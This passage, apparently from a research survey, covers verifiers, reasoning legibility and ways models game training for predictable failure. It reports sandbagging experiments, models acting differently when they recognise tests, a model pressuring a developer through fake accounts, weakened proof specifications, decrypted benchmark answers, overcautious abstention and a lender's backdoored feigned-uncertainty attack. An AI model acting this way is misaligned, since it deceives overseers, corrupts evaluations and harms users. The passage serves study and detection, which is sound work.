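A fatally flawed proof gets a reward of 0 if the prover rates it perfect and 0.24 if the prover describes its flaws accurately. A perfect proof with an accurate critique gets 1. Accurate self-assessment therefore always increases the reward, but a correct proof increases it much more. Before this training, the prover tended to rate its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

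The finished system, which tried many proofs and checked each one up to 64 times, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof, as an observer would want. But there were only four such problems across the three competitions on which the researchers tested it this way. Newer models have since proved much harder results.

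In this project, clarity and correctness were partly the same goal, because a proof with missing details lost marks. This may reduce the legibility tax, although Shao and colleagues didn't measure it. The method also depends on a sound verifier. In the last two rounds of training, software instead of mathematicians labelled the proofs, and it counted a proof as correct if repeated checks found no real flaw. A proof whose mistakes the verifier always missed would enter the verifier's training data as correct. The researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

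Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* that reinforcement learning improved their verifiers' scores on judging proofs but did not make them more precise on problems with a final answer. They conclude that current models often score proofs more on style or procedure than on validity.

All these methods assume that checking is easier than solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested this on difficult mathematics by having three models check their own solutions step by step. The models almost always judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This comparison is a weak test, though, because a model that gets 80% of its steps right can judge 80% of them correctly by accepting every step.

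Some verifiers are designed to help experts who can read only a few solutions. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tries to remove as many wrong solutions as possible while discarding very few right ones. One step of its method flags possible errors, and another checks whether they are real. The method puts completeness (keeping right solutions) first because an expert can still catch a wrong solution that gets through but never sees a right one that the software discards.

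### Are better reasoning models harder to read?

Many current models reason at length before they answer, and their training usually rewards only the final answer, as Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only training did. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that such training, unlike training a model to imitate written solutions, sets no limit on how far the model's language can drift from human language. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing performance.

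The second proof supports that conclusion less than it seems to. Sullivan and Koller measure drift over the reasoning and the answer together, and the measure grows without limit as a model stops writing things that people sometimes write. Suppose people give a certain wrong answer 10% of the time and the model gives it 0.001% of the time. That answer alone adds 0.1 × ln(10,000) = 0.92 to the drift, and if the model never gave it, the drift would be infinite. A model could therefore drift without limit by making fewer mistakes than people, even if its reasoning were perfectly clear. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They argue that on problems people can't solve, a right answer after human-like reasoning would mean that the words had changed their meaning, but this argument doesn't apply to problems that people can solve with clear reasoning.

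Their experiments test the reasoning more directly. They trained three small models on school mathematics and had other models guess the final answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. Two of the trained models were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitating written solutions. The third showed almost no difference, apparently because it could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Copies of the first two models trained with different random seeds also had more trouble following one another, so an observer who had learned to read one copy might have to start again with the next.

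There is some evidence of a legibility tax in a large model. Sullivan and Koller recount that DeepSeek's R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese as it reasoned, and that penalising this made it more readable but lowered its performance. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that R1-Zero, R1 and QwQ often mixed nonsense into their reasoning but then gave coherent final responses, while Claude models were more legible. The illegibility may come at least partly from how a company runs the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the test of R1 with a different provider, and the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30.

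Reasoning that looks odd to people may still help another model. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 open models tested on mathematics, science and logic, the more accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning (correlation −0.39). The researchers also had a weak model judge whether each piece of reasoning was right, and used an F₁ score to measure how well it found the wrong ones. The table shows four of the most accurate models.

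| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weak models (of 12) | F₁, planted mathematics errors | F₁, natural mathematics errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 0.832 | 0.470 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | not given | 0.630 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 0.901 | 0.846 |

The most accurate model's natural errors were the hardest to find. Part of the difference between models may arise because their natural errors fall on different problems, and the difference is smaller for planted errors. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models and also the most helpful to weak ones, so greater accuracy doesn't always make a model less legible. In science, helpfulness did not predict how well the weak model found errors once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the weak model lacked facts that clear reasoning can't replace.

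Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers, and newer models are more capable than the ones they studied. *Ring-Zero* (2026) studies a larger model and measures clarity by having a language model compare solutions to the same problem. This is weaker evidence than a timed test with people, because a strong language model may be able to follow steps that a person can't.

### Programs and formal proofs

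An observer can check a program by running it. *AdverMCTS* (2026) sets up a game between a solver that writes code and an attacker that searches for inputs on which the solver's candidate programs behave differently from one another. The solver must then handle these inputs as well as the few tests supplied with the problem. The game takes place while the system is answering, so it requires more computation but leaves the model's weights and capability unchanged.

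Formal verification goes further by using software to check a proof that the program meets a written specification, so the program's style can't affect the result. But *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes how a model trained to pass the check can weaken the specification until it is trivially true, exclude difficult inputs, or add an assumption that the checker accepts without proof. The result passes the check, but no engineer would want it. The paper therefore adds an audit that can overrule the verifier.

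Mathematicians face a related problem with proofs found by AI. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Terence Tao says these proofs often lack an account of how the result was reached, which journals expect. He suggests building separate collections of machine-made mathematics, including rough proofs that people then improve. People would do the translator's job after software had found a proof and, in some cases, checked it.

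## How training for predictable failure can be gamed

All these training methods reward a proxy for what the observer wants, such as low forecast error or few wrong answers, so the score can improve while the observer gains nothing. A model may learn a shortcut during training, or behave differently when it recognises a test. The company that owns a model can abuse the model's abstentions, and attackers can exploit the weaknesses that users have learned to avoid.

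### Better scores without better foresight

A measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law. A model can game its score without intending to, because training adjusts the weights in whatever way improves the score, and a shortcut may improve it faster than the intended behavior would.

One shortcut is to abstain too often. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 tasks, and its developer judges it by selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong. If it abstains on the 20 tasks it would get wrong, its selective risk is zero. The risk stays at zero if it also abstains on 40 tasks it could solve, but users then get 40 answers instead of 80. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, some models trained with ordinary policy gradients ended up abstaining on everything.

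Coverage alone doesn't show whether a model is too cautious or simply weak. A developer can find out with a *forced-answer test*, which makes the model answer the questions it abstained on. The overcautious model would get 40 of those 60 questions right. A model that could solve only 40 questions overall would get none of the 60 right, apart from lucky guesses.

A model can also score better by failing more often but more regularly. If skill is measured over the base rate, an observer gets no credit for predicting that a model will always fail, but the model can still raise the score by always failing on some recognisable group of tasks. Suppose a model is right on 80% of its tasks and its errors are scattered, so the observer's skill is 0. If it starts to fail on every task in one recognisable half, the observer can give those tasks a 100% chance of failure and the others 20%. The Brier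 score is then 0.08, against 0.24 for the base rate, so skill rises to 0.67 even though accuracy falls from 80% to 40%. This happened in the unmasked run of the password game, where the forecasts improved while the worst leak became more likely. A developer therefore has to measure capability and risk separately from foresight.

The third shortcut is to move failures to where the score doesn't measure them. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by searching longer replies for the password, and they recommend auditing trained models with measurements that training never used. Such an audit loses its value if the developer keeps retraining until a model passes. If each bad model has a 10% chance of passing by luck and the developer tries ten, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. Prover-verifier games instead build the gaming into training, so that the verifier can learn from the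 sneaky prover's tricks.

### Deliberate underperformance

A forced-answer test works only if the model does its best when it has to answer, so *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, undermines it. *Propensities Please* (2026) explains that sandbagging is hard to detect because underperformance is relative to what the model can do, which the tester may not know.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two earlier experiments. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a right answer might provide dangerous information, and it gave wrong answers to questions it otherwise answered correctly. In the other, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, then told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. Its results got worse, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Because the prompt supplied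 an instruction to underperform in the first experiment and a motive in the second, the experiments show that models can underperform selectively, but not how often they would do so without such prompts.

*Propensities Please* tests for sandbagging by comparing a model's accuracy under two conditions, which doesn't require knowing the model's full ability. A system prompt gives the model a reason to underperform covertly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the model then answers data-analysis questions. In one condition, it sees only the question. In the other, a note adds that it has already answered ten questions correctly, and that any model with more than ten right answers will have its capability for sabotage removed. Lower accuracy with the note is evidence of sandbagging, but a model that held back equally in both conditions would show no drop.

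*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies to language models a test that psychologists use to check whether someone is faking an impairment. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of getting 10 or fewer right that way is below one in a thousand, so a person who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the right answers and is avoiding them.

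When told to underperform, the small models in that study favored certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding right answers. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. If the right answers are evenly spread, a model that picks by position scores close to chance and appears not to know the answers.

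The lopsided choices are themselves suspicious, though. The follow-up proposes looking for them because researchers had already shown in 2025 that a model could defeat detectors based on accuracy alone. But these choices came from a small, old model following an instruction, and a more capable model might not leave such an obvious sign. *Below-Chance Blindness* also cites work by Tice and colleagues, who recovered hidden capability by injecting noise into models, a method that doesn't depend on the pattern of answers.

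### Models that recognise a test

A forecast based on tests is reliable only if the model fails about as often on the same kind of input in real use. If a model fails in 1% of tests but in 10% of real cases, more testing only makes the developer more certain of the wrong figure. Users who learn the model's error boundary from test results have the same problem. Foresight therefore requires consistent behavior between test and use, which cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls *evaluation invariance*.

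Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which cheema quotes, gives a reason to doubt that current models have this property. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge then scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behavior, both of which an observer would need in order to correct a forecast.

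peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured one such change. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes these as the same model with different safeguards. peralice put Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered an obvious way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered it only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests.

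If these figures held more widely, a model could seem to improve just by getting better at recognising tests. Suppose it cheats in 7% of the tests it recognises and in 34% of all other situations. Its measured cheating rate would fall from 28.6% to 12.4% as the share of tests it recognised rose from 20% to 80%, but it would still cheat 34% of the time in real use.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when tested, but according to the article, Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models were aware of the test.

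A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count bad behavior as evidence of a real problem even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

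Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, so a forecast based on the tests would have been too pessimistic. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified what the test was for.

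Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the test's true purpose or a false one moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions. This may explain the strong effect of peralice's line, which mentioned not only that the test was a benchmark but also what it measured.

Recognising a test can also distort measures of capability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the test's answers. A right answer obtained that way is weak evidence of how well the model would find information for a user.

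Some models may have only recently learned to recognize tests. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models. The finding came from Neo Research, whose tests included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). The same month, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal state largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on its behavior had so far been modest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

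Developers can respond by measuring the gap, as OpenAI has begun to do, and by relying less on tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. Monitoring observes the model in real use, so it doesn't depend on a convincing test, but it finds a failure only when the model has produced it or is about to.

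A developer could also use consistency training to teach a model to ignore signs that it is being tested. But as with the hints in Imran and colleagues' tests, the training might stop the model from mentioning its suspicion without stopping the suspicion from affecting its behavior.

### Owners who refuse service under cover of uncertainty

A model's owner can also deliberately misuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to turn away a certain group without openly rejecting them. The lender makes its model report low confidence for those applicants, then sends them to a slow and demanding review that many will abandon. A regulator sees few rejections and a lender that seems careful.

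To show that this is practical, the researchers built an attack called Mirage. They took an accurate, calibrated model and trained it further, using the ordinary loss for most inputs. For the chosen group, they instead trained it towards nearly even probabilities that still slightly favored the correct label. On loan data with two possible outcomes, the target was 60% for the correct outcome and 40% for the other. A lender that abstains when the model's confidence is below 80% would then abstain on nearly everyone in the group.

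The group in this experiment was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model's most likely label was right for 93.6% of them before the attack and 93.7% after it, so an accuracy audit would not detect it.

A calibration audit can detect the attack, because the model is right far more often than its confidence implies. The table shows the expected calibration error that Rabanser and colleagues measured on a set of reference cases. The last column gives the gap between confidence and accuracy at the single confidence level the attack assigned to the chosen group.

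| Task | Share of cases targeted | Accuracy: before | After | Calibration error: before | After | Gap at the targeted level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 2.2% | 91.7% | 91.8% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Income above $50,000 | 8.4% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph | 22.9% | 56.9% | 57.0% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Objects in photographs | 1.0% | 84.0% | 83.9% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 |

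The average error alone is a poor way to detect the attack. After the attack, the loan model's average error was still less than half that of the unattacked age model. The gap at a single level is more revealing, but it shrinks when other people whose results are genuinely uncertain fall into the same level. An auditor who tolerated gaps of up to 0.1 would catch the loan model but miss the income model.

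The auditor also needs to know that the confidence figures are genuine. A lender may refuse to hand over its model, and could invent figures if the auditor asked for them. Confidential Guardian therefore uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving a claim without revealing the information behind it. The lender first commits to one model, so it can't switch later. It then proves that this model produced each result on the reference cases, and that the gap at every level is below the auditor's limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

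On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, or about seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For the age model, the researchers estimated 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000. A larger model would need more computing power or fewer reference cases.

The check also misses the attack if the reference cases include too few people from the targeted group, and an auditor may not know which group to include. A model can be badly calibrated by accident, so failing the check is a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination. A lender could make the attack harder to detect by lowering confidence less, but the attack would then be less effective at singling people out.

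A calibration check would also miss a lender that made its model actually worse for one group, for instance by collecting little data about them. The model's low confidence would then be accurate, and the group would still be refused service. To detect this, a regulator would have to ask whether the lender could reasonably have built a better model, and compare how often each group ends up in the slow review.

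### Attackers who learn the same boundary

If users can learn where a model fails, attackers can too. Suppose a bank's filter misses 5% of fraudulent payments. If the misses are random, a fraudster gets through about once in 20 attempts. If the filter instead misses every fraud of one recognisable type and no others, the miss rate is still 5% as long as that type makes up 5% of fraud. Once fraudsters notice the pattern and use only that type, they get through every time.

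The usual reply is that the bank can learn the boundary too, and send all payments of that type to human reviewers. This leaves the bank better off only if the reviewers miss less than 5% of the fraud. If they catch 90%, one fraud attempt in ten still succeeds, which is worse for the bank than the scattered misses were. The bank also has to pay for reviewing the honest payments of that type.

But scattered misses are weaker protection than a 5% miss rate makes them seem. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, and may be able to repeat whatever worked. Attackers can use software to make many more attempts, and the bank has no particular type of payment to guard.

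Developers of language models already guard areas where they expect attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes classifiers that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Because the model had become better at cyberattacks, the company chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. These classifiers guard dangerous subjects rather than a learned error boundary, but they show how guarding against attacks can leave more honest requests unanswered.

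Rabanser and colleagues cite work by Lorenz and others in which attackers corrupt a model's training data or alter its inputs to trigger its fallback on inputs it could have handled. These attacks can do harm without causing any wrong answers. If they raise the share of cases that go to human reviewers from 5% to 50%, the reviewers have ten times as much work and may do worse as they get tired.

In the password game, forecastability training improved both predictability and security, which is some evidence about which effect is larger. But software had optimised the attacks against the original model, so Schwarzer and Niekum's main results don't show how the trained model would fare against an attacker who had studied it and adapted. The security gain also didn't depend on better forecasts, since minimising risk directly improved security about as much.

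A published description of a model's weak points might help an attacker find the worst prompt, but a forecast of how risky that prompt will be doesn't. A developer can also make failures foreseeable to some observers and not to others. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiments, a model's internal activations predicted failures better than the question's wording did. The company running a model can use those activations to withhold or reroute an answer when they predict a failure, but ordinary users who see only text have to rely on the company to act on the warning.
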